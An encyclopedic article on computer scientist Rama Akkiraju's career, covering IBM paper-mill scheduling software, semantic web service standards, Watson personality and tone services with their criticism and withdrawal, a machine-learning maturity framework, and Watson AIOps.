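# Rama Akkiraju's career in AI at IBM Research, IBM Watson and Nvidia

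## Education, positions and honors

Rama Akkiraju is an Indian-born American computer scientist who builds AI systems for businesses. She is a vice president at Nvidia, where she leads "AI for IT", which makes AI tools for the company's own staff and operations. Before that she worked at IBM for more than two decades, first in IBM Research and later in IBM Watson, the division and brand that sold AI services to businesses. IBM named her an IBM Fellow, its highest technical title, in 2019.

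Nvidia's biography of Akkiraju lists early work on decision support, electronic marketplaces and semantic web services (online services with descriptions that software can read in order to find and combine them). It credits her with leading a standard for such services at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. At Watson she moved to services that estimate a writer's personality or mood from text, and then to AIOps, the use of AI to detect, explain and help fix faults in a company's computer systems.

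### Timeline

Jawaharlal Nehru Technological University Anantapur's *Distinguished Alumni* (2023), a list of 69 graduates, records Akkiraju's bachelor's degree in electronics and communication engineering under 1993. This is the earliest date in her record and one of the best supported. IBM's public directory (IBM, 2026) lists her as a Fellow under 2019. Most dates in between come from the Wikipedia article *Rama Akkiraju*, as it stood in May 2023. Her employers' and hosts' biographies confirm many of the steps but seldom date them.

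| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Bachelor's degree in electronics, JNTU Anantapur, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh | Jawaharlal Nehru Technological University Anantapur |
| 1995 | Master's degree in computer science, Utah State University | Wikipedia; Nvidia confirms the degree without school or year |
| Probably between 1995 and 2003 | Start at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center in New York, with a later move to IBM Almaden in California | Wikipedia for the order; Nvidia for both laboratories |
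| 2004 | MBA, New York University's Stern School of Business | Wikipedia for the year; Nvidia for the degree and a gold medal |
| 2014 | IBM Master Inventor | Wikipedia for the year |
| 2015 to 2019 | Distinguished Engineer and Director of Engineering, IBM Watson | Wikipedia |
| 2019 | IBM Fellow | IBM |
| About 2020 | Chief technology officer (CTO) of AI Operations, IBM | Nvidia for the post, without a date |
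| Probably between April 2021 and May 2023 | Move to Nvidia | Wikipedia for the later limit |

Her public biographies do not give the dates she joined IBM or Nvidia, but other dates narrow both down. Her Wikipedia article already listed Nvidia as her employer in May 2023. If she had by then worked at IBM for more than twenty years without a break, she must have joined before May 2003 and taken the New York MBA while working there. She was probably still at IBM in the spring of 2021, since the same article lists an April 2021 InformationWeek report on IBM's AIOps plans among her public appearances.

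Biographies from different years describe her work during the Watson period. According to *Rama Akkiraju*, an undated author's note in App Developer Magazine, she led an IBM group called User Technologies, which inferred people's personalities, emotions and intentions from their social media posts. An early biography at ISSIP, the International Society of Service Innovation Professionals, must date from after July 2018, because it includes an honor from that month, and probably from before April 2019, because it calls her a Distinguished Engineer rather than a Fellow. By then she was a director at Watson, running the AI operations teams and heading the work on conversation between people and computers.

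Akkiraju's Watson years are given as 2015 to 2019, but the end date is uncertain. CITRIS's *Meet the 2020 Women in Tech Initiative Athena Awards Winners* (2020), an announcement from a research center that spans four University of California campuses, still listed her as a director in the Watson division in January 2020, and gave her title as both Fellow and Distinguished Engineer. Aspen Institute's *Rama Akkiraju* gives her later position as CTO of AI Operations in IBM's Automation Division. Nvidia describes what looks like the same job as CTO of a product, IBM Watson AI Operations. The product may have kept the Watson name while the team moved to another part of the company, but the biographies don't confirm this.

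Her present title also varies by source. Nvidia calls her "vice president of AI for IT", as did her old university in December 2023. Some event programs use "AI/ML for IT" (ML is machine learning). The Female Quotient, a company that promotes women in business, calls her Vice President of Enterprise AI in its undated profile, *Rama Akkiraju*. The profile describes her work on an in-house platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The platform gives engineering, supply chain and IT teams a common set of models, rules and safety checks. This work is close enough to the AI for IT job that "Enterprise AI" is probably a new label for the same post, and no news report indicates a later move.

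### What the IBM titles mean

IBM promotes engineers for technical merit as well as for managing people, and most of Akkiraju's titles belong to the technical track. She rose from Distinguished Engineer, a senior rank on that track, to IBM Fellow in 2019. When IBM introduced its 2020 Fellows, it listed several, including Ajay Apte and Catherine Crawford, as Distinguished Engineers at the time.

Master Inventor is a separate recognition that IBM awards in yearly classes to employees with a strong record of patents. IBM also gives Invention Achievement Awards for patents, in numbered "plateaus". One IBM researcher lists the first plateau in 2019, and the fourth in 2022 along with the Master Inventor title. Akkiraju's biographies also describe her as a member of the IBM Academy, an internal society of the company's technical leaders.

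IBM Fellow ranks above all of these. IBM calls it the company's "pre-eminent technical distinction" and grants it for outstanding and sustained technical achievement and leadership in fields from engineering and programming to services and design. IBM's directory of Fellows begins with the 1963 class, which included John Backus, who led the creation of the programming language Fortran. By 19 March 2026 IBM had appointed 341 Fellows, of whom 74 were still active. Eight people received the title in 2019, twelve in 2020 and two in 2026, and the directory lists no class for 2025. Fellows stay in the directory after leaving the company, as Akkiraju has.

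IBM publishes less about how it picks its Fellows. eWEEK's *IBM Selects New Class of 11 IBM Fellows*, a report on the class of 2017, mentions four criteria that every candidate must meet, beginning with sustained innovation in some of the world's most important technologies. IBM does not explain on its Fellows page who nominates candidates or who decides. The title is an employer's judgment of its own staff, but IBM awards it rarely, and it is the easiest of Akkiraju's listed honors to verify.

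### Honors and outside roles

Forbes featured Akkiraju in Mariya Yao's article *Meet These Incredible Women Advancing A.I. Research* on 18 May 2017. Her biographies usually list this first among her outside honors, but call it Forbes's "Top 20 Women in AI Research", a name Forbes did not use. Two universities published notices about other women in the article. Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, in *Latanya Sweeney Featured in Forbes List* (2017), counted "more than 20 women". The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, in *Prof. Marie desJardins named by Forbes as one of 21 women*, counted 21 and described them as educators, researchers and business leaders who drive the development and use of AI, which is the closest thing to a stated basis for selection. Neither university mentions a ranking or a jury, so "Top 20" looks like a later description of one journalist's choice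 of people to profile.

Fortune magazine included Akkiraju in a feature called "A-Team in AI" in July 2018. In 2019, the technology publisher Enterprise Management 360 put her on a list of ten pioneering women in AI and machine learning. Her biographies don't explain either choice.

In 2020, Akkiraju won the Athena Award for executive leadership. The Women in Tech Initiative at the University of California, which CITRIS and the Banatao Institute run with Berkeley's College of Engineering, gives the award in four categories, and peers and colleagues nominate the candidates. CITRIS mentions her research and W3C work but focuses on her support for other women's careers. It credits her with recruiting, mentoring and promoting technical women inside and outside IBM, teaching on leadership courses for them, and speaking to schoolgirls about computer science. It also says women made up 49 percent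 of her 30-member team at Watson, though at least one of those figures must be approximate. The early-career award that year went to Joy Buolamwini, whose MIT thesis had found racial and gender bias in AI services from several companies, including IBM.

In 2022, Akkiraju was named "USA Industry Innovator of the Year" by Women in AI and "AI Industry Leader of the Year" by Women Leaders in Data & AI, according to Nvidia. The American Society of Engineers of Indian Origin made her its Engineer of the Year for AI in 2023.

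Besides the Fellow title, Akkiraju received three IBM Corporate Technical Awards, according to *Rama Akkiraju*, a speaker's biography from the Bangalore branch of the engineers' association IEEE. The biography describes them as IBM's highest annual technical awards to individuals, given for contributions with a significant effect on the business. Her papers have won four best-paper awards in AI and operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Wikipedia gives dates for two of them, a WAEC99 award in 1999 and the *Decision Sciences Journal*'s best-article award in 2009.

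Akkiraju's main role outside her jobs was at ISSIP, a professional society for people who study and improve services. She was its president in 2018 and later sat on its strategy committee. ISSIP also gave her two Excellence in Service Innovation awards, in 2019 for the Watson personality and emotion services and in 2020 for AI operations. Both came soon after she led the society, so they deserve less weight as outside recognition than the Athena Award.

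She has also co-chaired the AI council at CompTIA, a trade association for the technology industry. In November 2020, CompTIA published a discussion by the council's experts of *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harms of social media. While at IBM, she belonged to the "Virtually Human" working group of the Aspen Institute, an American policy organization. She has served on program committees for conferences of IEEE and the computing society ACM.

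### How good the record is

Most of these biographies derive from one text. The early ISSIP biography and the IEEE Bangalore one both describe her Watson work with the phrase "natural, personalized and compassionate conversations", and Nvidia uses it too, with an extra comma. A later ISSIP biography matches IEEE Bangalore's almost word for word. Speakers and award winners commonly supply their own biographies, so the overlap is not unusual, but where the four pages agree, they count as roughly one source.

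Wikipedia isn't a fully independent check on that text either, because its article now carries a notice that a major contributor appears to have a close connection with the subject. The article is also the only source for several years in the timeline, including the year of the Utah State degree. Nothing contradicts those years, and they fit the better-documented ones.

Sources disagree about when the Enterprise Management 360 list was published. Nvidia and IEEE Bangalore date it to April 2019, and Wikipedia to December 2019. CITRIS mentioned the honor in January 2020 without dating it, which is compatible with either month. Nvidia and IEEE Bangalore share their wording, so they should not count as two independent sources against Wikipedia, and only the year 2019 is safe to state.

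The counts of papers and patents need the most care, because they depend on when somebody last updated the text.

| Biography | Post at the time | Papers | Patents issued | Patents pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSIP, early version | Distinguished Engineer, IBM | over 50 | over a dozen | 20+ |
| IEEE Bangalore | CTO of AI Operations, IBM | over 100 | 30+ | 25+ |
| Aspen Institute | CTO of AI Operations, IBM | over 100 | 45+ | 25+ |
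| Nvidia | Vice president, Nvidia | over 100 | 50+ | 25+ |

The rise in patents is plausible, since applications take years to become patents and more than 20 were already pending at the start. The rise in papers is harder to believe at face value. CITRIS gave the count as "over 100" in January 2020, at most eighteen months after ISSIP gave it as "over 50". Fifty new papers in that time would be extraordinary for a director with teams to run. More likely, the lower number was out of date or the two counts include different kinds of publication. "Over 100" has since stayed the same through a change of employer, so it is better treated as a round figure than as a current total.

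## IBM Research: scheduling software and descriptions of web services

Akkiraju's best-documented work at IBM Research comes from two projects. In the late 1990s, she was part of a group at the Watson laboratory in New York that built scheduling software for paper manufacturers. By the mid-2000s, she was working on semantic web services.

### Scheduling for paper mills

A paper machine turns pulp into very wide reels. A second machine, the winder, slices each reel into the narrower rolls that customers have ordered, and the mill ships the rolls by truck or rail. A planner has to decide which machine makes each order, in what sequence, how to cut the reels and how to load the vehicles.

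These decisions interfere with one another. Cutting a 200-inch reel into four 43-inch rolls and one 27-inch roll leaves one inch of waste, called trim loss. But a cutting plan with little waste can produce rolls in an order that fills trucks badly, and freight can reach 15 percent of the selling price. Mills typically assigned orders to machines by hand, then used one program for cutting and another for shipping. *Cooperative Multi-Objective Decision-Support for the Paper Industry*, a 1999 paper by Murthy, Akkiraju and colleagues in the journal *Interfaces*, describes a system that planned all the stages together.

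The system used an existing design called an asynchronous team, or A-Team, which lead author Sesh Murthy had worked on as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Each agent is a program with its own method for making or changing schedules. The agents share a pool of candidate schedules, and no central program directs them. They are much simpler than the language-model agents of Akkiraju's later work at Nvidia.

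- **Constructors** build schedules from the list of orders. One constructor might use linear programming, a standard method for finding the cheapest plan within fixed limits. Another might sort the orders by due date and give each one to the machine that scores best on cost and lateness.
- **Improvers** change schedules already in the pool. They swap orders between mills, merge short production runs of the same paper, or move an awkward roll size to a run where it wastes less.
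- **Destroyers** delete poor schedules, which keeps the pool small and the improvers busy with promising ones.

The methods make up for one another's weaknesses. For instance, linear programming is fast but may split one customer's order between distant mills, so other routines try to regroup the parts of the order.

Most scheduling packages of the time combined conflicting goals into one weighted score and returned only the schedule that scored best. Murthy and colleagues objected that planners seldom know the right weights in advance, and that the weights change with the market. Their system scored each schedule separately on profitability, customer satisfaction and disruption to manufacturing. It showed the planner only the "non-dominated" schedules, those that no other schedule in the pool beat on every goal.

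Suppose schedule A costs $100,000 and delivers five orders late, B costs $110,000 and delivers two late, and C costs $120,000 and delivers six late. A costs less than C and has fewer late orders, so the planner doesn't see C. B costs more than A but has fewer late orders, so the planner sees both and decides whether three fewer late orders are worth $10,000.

The group left that choice to the planner partly because the planner was responsible for the result. They also believed software could not fully capture an experienced planner's knowledge of a mill. In one example from the paper, the system offers 24 ways to cut a production run. The planner hides those that need more than seven knife setups or leave more than two orders short, then drags rolls between cutting patterns by hand. The edited schedule can go back into the pool for the agents to improve, which an earlier IBM scheduling product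 did not allow.

The system also treated limits such as some mills' maximum of one winder setup an hour as goals rather than fixed rules, so it could show the production manager a schedule that broke a limit, along with the gain from doing so. The manager could then decide whether to allow it. One customer regularly achieved zero trim loss by letting some orders run short and making up the shortfall from stock.

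The savings figures all come from one customer, Madison Paper Industries, and Murthy and colleagues took them from trade magazines:

- 6 tons less trim loss a day
- 10 percent lower freight costs
- $2 million to $3 million saved on trim and transport at the Madison mill within a year of starting to use the system
- a payback period of less than one year

The paper also values the trim and freight savings at millions of dollars a year each, which is hard to reconcile with a combined figure of $2 million to $3 million. The combined figure comes from a 1996 article and the separate ones from a 1998 article, so the savings may have grown. In the most direct test, Madison's staff ran the same orders through their old cutting program and IBM's, and IBM's consistently saved more than two inches of trim, or about 1 percent of a 200-inch reel. This is good evidence for the cutting module, but it did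 not test the benefit of planning all stages together. IBM had installed the system at "several" North American mills, but the paper gives no exact number.

Akkiraju's individual contribution is hard to isolate. Akkiraju, Keskinocak and colleagues (1998) reported in *Multi Machine Scheduling*, a conference paper on assigning orders to machines and sequencing them, that the A-Team did very well in experiments compared with schedulers alone. She is listed first, but the four names are in alphabetical order, so this does not show that she led the work. On the 1999 paper, Murthy comes first and the next five names, beginning with Akkiraju's, are alphabetical. She also co-wrote a follow-up, *Scheduling Solutions for the Paper Industry* (Keskinocak, Wu and colleagues, 2002). Her name on all three papers shows that she was a regular member of the group, as was Richard Goodwin, who later worked with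 her on web services.

### Adding meaning to web service descriptions

A web service is a program that other programs can call over a network. The Web Services Description Language (WSDL), a W3C format, describes the operations a service offers, the data each one takes and returns, and how to call it, but not what the data mean.

*Web Service Semantics* (Akkiraju, Farrell and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the problem with two services that each take a piece of text and return a number. One takes a company's name and returns its share price, and the other takes an item number and a date and returns the quantity available. A program that reads only the WSDL files cannot tell that they do different jobs.

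Their proposal, WSDL-S, links parts of a WSDL file to an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relationships between them. In their purchase-order example, a field named "EANCode" links to the concept "ItemCode", and the whole operation links to a concept for requesting a purchase order. WSDL-S can also specify what must be true before a call (the customer has an account) and what will be true afterwards (the item is reserved). If fields and concepts do not match one to one, a link can point to conversion rules, for example to join two address lines into one street address.

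The best-known alternative, OWL-S, was a separate language for describing services. Developers using it had to describe a service's inputs and outputs a second time and write their vocabulary in OWL. WSDL-S kept everything in the file developers already had and allowed any vocabulary language. Akkiraju and colleagues accepted that OWL-S could express more, but thought an extension of an existing industry standard was more likely to be adopted.

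A later guide, *Semantic Annotations for WSDL and XML Schema* (Akkiraju and Sapkota, 2007), gives a small worked example of matching. A buyer's program needs to check whether a supplier has an item, a common step before a purchase order. The supplier offers a service for this but uses different words.

| Buyer's field | Linked concept | Supplier's field | Linked concept | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
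| itemCode | PartNumber | SKU | SKU | Through the ontology, which lists SKU as a kind of PartNumber |
| date | DueDate | deliveryDate | DueDate | Same concept |
| qty | Quantity | numBundles | Quantity | Same concept |
| itemConfirmation (the answer) | AvailabilityConfirmation | conf (the answer) | AvailabilityConfirmation | Same concept |

A program could not pair "itemCode" with "SKU" (stock keeping unit, a product code) from the field names alone. With the links, it can look up both concepts and find the relation between them.

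The example also has weak points. SKUs are only one kind of part number, so the supplier's service might still be unable to use the buyer's code. If a bundle holds ten items, "qty" and "numBundles" are different amounts even though both link to "Quantity". The quality of the matching also depends on the vocabulary and the links, which somebody has to create.

### From submission to standard

WSDL-S began as a proposal from a University of Georgia laboratory, which revised it with IBM. It was never a W3C standard. Kunal Verma, one of the Georgia authors, announced a joint technical note to a W3C mailing list in June 2005. Verma (2005) states that the authors are listed alphabetically, so Akkiraju's first place is again no evidence of leadership. The remaining authors were Joel Farrell and Marc-Thomas Schmidt of IBM, and John Miller, Meenakshi Nagarajan and Amit Sheth of Georgia.

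In November 2005, W3C published WSDL-S as a Member Submission, a document that a member organization offers for discussion without W3C's endorsement. W3C was already planning a working group on the subject. In W3C's response to the submission, *Team Comment on Web Service Semantics*, Bournez (2005) called annotations like those in WSDL-S "an obvious first step" in connecting web services with semantic web technology.

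The working group ran from April 2006 to August 2007 under Jacek Kopecký. According to its W3C summary page, *Semantic Annotations for WSDL Working Group*, the group based its design on WSDL-S. The result, SAWSDL, became a W3C Recommendation, the organization's term for a finished standard. The specification, *Semantic Annotations for WSDL and XML Schema* (Farrell and Lausen, 2007), keeps the links to outside concepts and allows several on one element, but drops the special elements for preconditions and effects. It also has separate rules for converting the service's data to the vocabulary and back.

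| Document | Status at W3C | Akkiraju's part |
|---|---|---|
| WSDL-S, November 2005 | Member Submission, not endorsed | One of seven authors |
| SAWSDL, August 2007 | Recommendation | Working group member; Farrell and Holger Lausen were the editors |
| SAWSDL usage guide, August 2007 | Working Group Note, a supporting document | Editor, with Brahmananda Sapkota |

Nvidia's biography credits Akkiraju with leading a W3C standard, which is more than these documents show. She co-wrote the proposal behind the standard, belonged to the group that produced it, and edited the guide to its use. She may have led IBM's side informally, but Farrell, the only other IBM employee on the group's membership list, was an editor of the standard itself.

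### Combining services

Sometimes no single service can answer a request. Akkiraju and Sapkota change their example so that the ontology no longer connects part numbers with SKUs, and the buyer's request then fails to match the supplier's service. But if another service converts part numbers to SKUs, a program can use the links to chain it to the supplier's service, a process called service composition.

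The chain in the guide assumes that each service works as described. Real services can fail or give unexpected results, a problem Akkiraju had already worked on with Goodwin, Verma and Prashant Doshi, who was then at the University of Illinois at Chicago. *Dynamic Workflow Composition Using Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi, Goodwin and colleagues, 2004) treated composition as a series of choices with uncertain results. A Markov decision process assigns a probability and a value to each possible result of an action, which here is a call to a service. Its solution is a rule for the best next action in every situation. Since the true probabilities are unknown at the start, the system revised its estimates as it observed how services behaved, and then planned again. Doshi and colleagues tested the method on a supply-chain scenario.

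Akkiraju and Goodwin later worked on Mashup Advisor, a tool that suggested additions to unfinished "mashups", small web applications that combine data or services from several sources.

### How widely people used semantic web services

Semantic web services had very little public use in the years around the standard. In *Deployed Semantic Services for the Common User of the Web*, Klusch and Zhing searched the web and an archive of scientific papers between January 2007 and February 2008 for descriptions in four formats, including WSDL-S and SAWSDL. They found 1,439 valid descriptions, but only about 65, or 4 percent, were outside collections researchers had made to test search tools. OWL-S was the most common format among those 65 or so. A search in December found about 600 ordinary WSDL descriptions.

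SAWSDL was only months old by then, so the count measures the field better than it measures the standard. It also leaves out services inside company networks, where firms would be most likely to use something like a purchase-order service. Klusch and Zhing had no evidence of how many of these internal services existed.

*Semantic Web Service Search*, a survey by Klusch, Kapahnke and colleagues from about 2015, still found no central, authoritative public directory of semantic services, although tens of thousands of web services were available. Matching worked fairly well on test collections. In a 2012 contest, the best tool for SAWSDL scored 0.84 out of 1 for average precision, a measure of how well it ranked relevant services above irrelevant ones. The survey also lists applications in factories, health care and business process management. But it was still unclear whether the benefits justified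 the extra work of describing services this way, and Klusch and colleagues called for comparative studies to settle the question.

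## IBM Watson: language services, a maturity framework and AIOps

At IBM Watson, Akkiraju's team worked on AI services that other companies could call from their own software. One of them, Personality Insights, scored a writer's personality from a piece of their writing, and another, Tone Analyzer, scored the tone of a text.

### Personality Insights

Personality Insights accepted emails, text messages, tweets and forum posts, according to IBM. It scored the writer on needs, values and the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It could also predict what kinds of things the person might like to buy.

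Early versions relied partly on a fixed dictionary of psychologically meaningful words. IBM later switched to a model that learned from examples which words went with which traits. *25 Tweets to Know You* (Arnoux, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes the newer method. Akkiraju was one of its six authors, all from IBM's Almaden laboratory.

1. The team advertised on Twitter for people willing to share their tweets and take a 50-question personality survey. They used 1,323 people who had each written at least 200 tweets, not counting retweets.
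2. They converted each word into a list of 200 numbers, using an existing model called GloVe that gives similar numbers to words used in similar ways. They then averaged the lists to get a single list for each person.
3. For each trait, they trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar lists.
4. They tested the predictions on people they had left out of the training.

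The predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with people's own survey answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An older method based on short phrases averaged about 0.26 on the same data. The new model did about as well with 25 tweets as the older method did with 200, which mattered because a typical Twitter user had only about 22 public posts.

Arnoux and colleagues called 0.33 a "moderate" correlation. It is weak for judging one person, since the predictions account for only about 11 percent of the variation in people's answers. IBM's documentation also gave an average error of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is little evidence of accuracy because most people score fairly close to the average. If scores in the Twitter sample followed a bell curve, a program that ignored the tweets and gave everyone the average score would also have been off by about 0.12.

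Other methods did not do much better. Two academic teams had reached average correlations of 0.35 and 0.39 on social media text. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports 0.29 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which worked from Facebook posts without training for the task. The people and texts differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest IBM's model was not unusually bad. Social media posts may not reveal much about how people answer a personality survey.

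### Criticism and withdrawal

A more serious problem appeared when researchers tried the service on transcribed speech rather than social media. For *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews* (2019), Hickman, Tay and Woo asked people to record a short video about a personal experience, a dream or an opinion. They ran the transcripts through Personality Insights and compared the resulting scores for 166 people with the speakers' own survey answers and with ratings by three doctoral students who had watched the videos.

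| Trait | Tweets: correlation with self-ratings (Arnoux and colleagues) | Videos: correlation with self-ratings (Hickman and colleagues) | Videos: correlation with observers' ratings (Hickman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 0.42 | −0.20 | −0.41 |

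People whom the service rated as more neurotic tended to seem less neurotic to themselves and to the observers. When Hickman and colleagues asked IBM about this, the company replied that neuroticism scores sometimes did not correlate with the other traits as expected, and that it planned a correction. It declined to share the correlations between traits from its own tests.

The study was limited because its videos averaged just over three minutes, while the service needed about 3,000 words to reach its best accuracy, and because nobody was applying for a real job. A single human observer also did poorly, matching people's self-ratings slightly less closely than the service did on openness and agreeableness. But companies were already using automated personality scores in hiring, so the poor results on short interviews were still relevant.

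Hickman and colleagues also relay a deeper objection, that a model trained on survey answers learns how people describe themselves, including their mistakes and their wish to look good. Even perfect predictions would only reproduce those descriptions. Ratings from family or coworkers might make better training data.

IBM stopped accepting new users of Personality Insights on 1 December 2020 and scheduled the remaining instances for deletion on 1 December 2021, according to its programming reference page *Class PersonalityInsightsV3*. It offered no direct replacement. In *Watson PI Deprecated* (2020), a thread on IBM's community forum, Sean Sodha said IBM was withdrawing the service because it had been "frozen" for several years. He did not mention accuracy or ethics. If the freeze had begun by early 2019, the correction to neuroticism may never have been made.

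### Tone Analyzer

Akkiraju led the team that developed Tone Analyzer, according to Smithsonian magazine's *IBM's Tone Analyzer Could Save You From Sending That Awkward Email*. The experimental 2015 version scored text for emotions such as anger, social traits such as agreeableness, and style, such as how confident or tentative it sounded. It also suggested synonyms for words that might give the wrong impression.

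In her article *IBM: Humanizing Digital Conversations* (2016), Akkiraju distinguished emotion, which is what a person feels, from tone, which is how the person chooses to express it, possibly to affect somebody else. She wrote that software, like human listeners, can detect only what people express. She wanted chatbots to use these signals, for example by acknowledging a customer's frustration before offering help.

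The early version often missed context. A Smithsonian magazine reporter gave it a hostile email containing the words "stupidity" and "idiot", and it scored the email high for agreeableness. It also marked "missing" in "I'm missing you" as negative. Akkiraju replied that sarcasm, humor and innuendo were hard problems for the whole field, and that future versions would almost certainly handle context better.

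In 2017, IBM added a version for customer service with seven tones: frustrated, satisfied, excited, polite, impolite, sad and sympathetic. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that IBM first trained it on customer support conversations from Twitter. Akkiraju and several Watson colleagues used similar data in *Touch Your Heart* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2018), a study with the University of Rochester. The team collected 1.5 million Twitter conversations between customers and 62 brands. Crowdworkers rated 500 of them for 53 tones, which the team reduced to eight. Seven closely match the tones in IBM's product, and the eighth is "anxious".

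Hu and colleagues found that customers tended to sound less sad and less frustrated after an empathetic reply. They then trained a chatbot to answer in a chosen tone, and people judged its replies to be as appropriate as human agents' replies and more empathetic. The finding about customers' moods is less secure than the size of the dataset suggests, because almost 88 percent of the conversations ended after one reply. Probably only about 60 of the 500 rated conversations could show a change in the customer's tone.

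IBM had also retired Tone Analyzer by February 2023, according to *Deprecated and discontinued features*, a notice from BMC, a software company that had built the service into its chatbot. IBM's Watson language library still includes a model with the same seven tones, as IBM's *Tone classification* shows.

### A maturity framework for machine learning

In *Characterizing machine learning process*, Akkiraju, Sinha and colleagues (2018) turned what they had learned from building such services into advice for other companies. They proposed a maturity framework, a scale of levels by which an organization judges how disciplined a process is. Among the paper's authors, Vibha Sinha, Anbang Xu and Jalal Mahmud had worked on the tweet study, and Zhe Liu on the chatbot. The others were Pritam Gundecha, Xiaotong Liu and John Schumacher. A conference version followed in 2020.

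The framework adapts one that Watts Humphrey published for software development in 1988. Humphrey described five levels:

- **Initial:** nobody controls the process, so it cannot improve in an orderly way.
- **Repeatable:** strict management of commitments, costs, schedules and changes makes the process stable.
- **Defined:** the organization has specified its process, so teams can follow it consistently.
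- **Managed:** the organization measures the process in detail, beyond cost and schedule.
- **Optimizing:** it has a basis for improving the process continuously.

Akkiraju and colleagues argued that machine learning needed its own maturity framework because a model learns its behavior from data. An ordinary program should do what its programmers specified, apart from bugs, but a model will usually make some mistakes even when everyone has done their job. Its quality also depends on data that companies often handle carelessly. The team had seen companies lose training data when someone upgraded a laptop or shut down a server, which left them without a good way to improve a model they were still using.

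The framework covers a model's development from setting its goal, through collecting, labeling and preparing data, to training, testing and deployment, with somebody in charge of each stage. The person who leads training, for example, is not allowed to see the test cases, which makes it harder to tune the model to them. After deployment, examples from real use go back into training, an idea Akkiraju later used at Nvidia. Services like Personality Insights, which customers could not retrain, fell short of this standard, since the authors considered such models "not very useful".

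The row on goal setting shows how the levels work. Its example is sentiment analysis, which detects whether a text is positive or negative. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors use face recognition to contrast a vague goal with a precise one. The last column here applies the levels to face recognition.

| Level | What the framework describes | What it could mean for face recognition |
|---|---|---|
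| Initial | A vague ambition, with no stated users, industries or type of data | "Build a world-class face recognition AI model" |
| Repeatable | A target such as 90 percent accuracy on any data, with no idea whether it is achievable | "Recognize faces with 90 percent accuracy" |
| Defined | Agreement that scope matters, and some clarity about uses and users' needs | The team asks who will use the model and whose faces it will see |
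| Managed | Targets that the team revises after each version and explains to clients | The goal lists the groups the model must handle and the tests it must pass, and the team updates both |
| Optimizing | A clear purpose, automatic monitoring, and open statements about training data, known biases and unsuitable uses | Clients also learn which groups the model handles badly and where they should not use it |

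In the authors' precise version, the model must detect specified genders, age groups, races and ethnicities with at least 90 percent accuracy, and the test data must contain an even mix of these groups. Data scientists can build and test a model against this requirement, and the company has to decide early whom the model must work for.

It still doesn't guarantee fair results. Suppose the test contains ten groups of equal size. A model that is right every time for nine groups and wrong every time for the tenth scores 90 percent and meets the goal. The company would need to set a minimum for each group as well as an overall target. Joy Buolamwini's thesis had already shown that this is a practical concern.

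### Bias, disclosure and explanation

The authors blamed unwanted bias on a lack of discipline in setting goals. They argued that because all statistical models rely on patterns in data, a company has to specify in advance which patterns are unacceptable and test for them. This is better than leaving the whole problem to data scientists, but it puts too much weight on one cause. In their own chapter on data, they wrote that poor selection can make a training set unrepresentative and accepted that few organizations can afford to collect data that covers everyone, so a team with a good goal may still lack the data to meet it.

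Customers can also use a model for a task it wasn't designed for. The authors give the example of customers who start using a sentiment model trained on tweets to analyze call-center conversations. The model makes more mistakes on the calls, and retraining it on them may make it less accurate on tweets. Personality Insights had much the same problem when Hickman and colleagues tried it on interviews.

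Since no model can be completely free of bias, Akkiraju and colleagues thought companies should declare what they trained a model on and what biases they know about. They compared this to a nutrition label on packaged food, which lets people decide whether a snack is right for them. The comparison works for a company choosing a model, but less well for a job applicant, who may never see the label and can't choose a different model. Telling an employer that a model is unreliable for some applicants does not protect those applicants if the employer uses it anyway.

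The authors acknowledged that companies also have reasons to leave information off the label. IBM published the source of Personality Insights' training data and two overall accuracy figures, but it would not give Hickman and colleagues the correlations that might have explained the neuroticism scores.

The authors took a middle position on how explainable a model needs to be. A bank may have to justify a loan decision to an auditor, while a company tracking opinions of its products on social media can accept a less transparent model. They also mention the argument that patients take medicines nobody fully understands, but leave open whether it applies to business. The comparison leaves out clinical trials, which give people reason to trust a poorly understood medicine if they show that it works. A model whose answers can't be explained therefore needs especially good evidence of its accuracy.

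Matching the explanation to a model's use is sensible, but that use can change. A company might first use a model to monitor opinions about its products and later apply it to employees' messages, where a mistake could affect somebody's career. The framework's highest transparency level offers better protection than a label because it lets users challenge individual predictions and point out what the model has learned wrongly.

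Little evidence supports the framework. The levels come from the authors' experience, and they did not compare organizations at different levels to see whether the higher ones built better or fairer models. The paper prints only nine rows of the framework, and some of the levels in them have weak requirements. In the row on bias, an organization can reach "managed" by being aware of explicit and implicit biases. At "optimizing" it must also measure the risk and inform the people concerned, but the row does not require it to reduce the bias. The framework is most useful as a checklist of questions that a company might otherwise forget to ask.

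### Watson AIOps

The maturity paper uses "AI operations" to mean keeping AI models running well. Akkiraju's next job was chief technology officer of Watson AIOps, which IBM announced on 5 May 2020. Despite the similar name, AIOps means using AI to keep other computer systems running.

The product addressed a common problem in large companies, where one fault can set off alerts in many connected systems and engineers have to work out where it started. Rockwood (2020), writing for IBM on the day of the announcement, said finding the source could take hours or even days.

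Suppose a faulty update stops an online shop's payment program from reaching its database. The payment program records connection errors in its log, a running record of what it does. Customers' orders start to fail, and separate monitoring tools send alerts about the database, the payments and the website. IBM's descriptions suggest how the software would handle this:

1. It notices that the log entries look unusual.
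2. It groups the alerts that seem to share a cause, so engineers see one incident instead of dozens of separate warnings.
3. It traces the unusual entries back to a likely source, in this case the database connection.
4. It shows engineers similar incidents from the past, which may include a fix that worked.

IBM's *Unlock the power of AIOps* describes the grouping and the search for past incidents in a later version of the product. Watson AIOps also worked with the messaging service Slack, so engineers could deal with an incident where they were already talking. Engineers still need to check the suggested cause, because alerts that arrive together may coincide by chance, and the first system to raise an alarm isn't always the first to fail.

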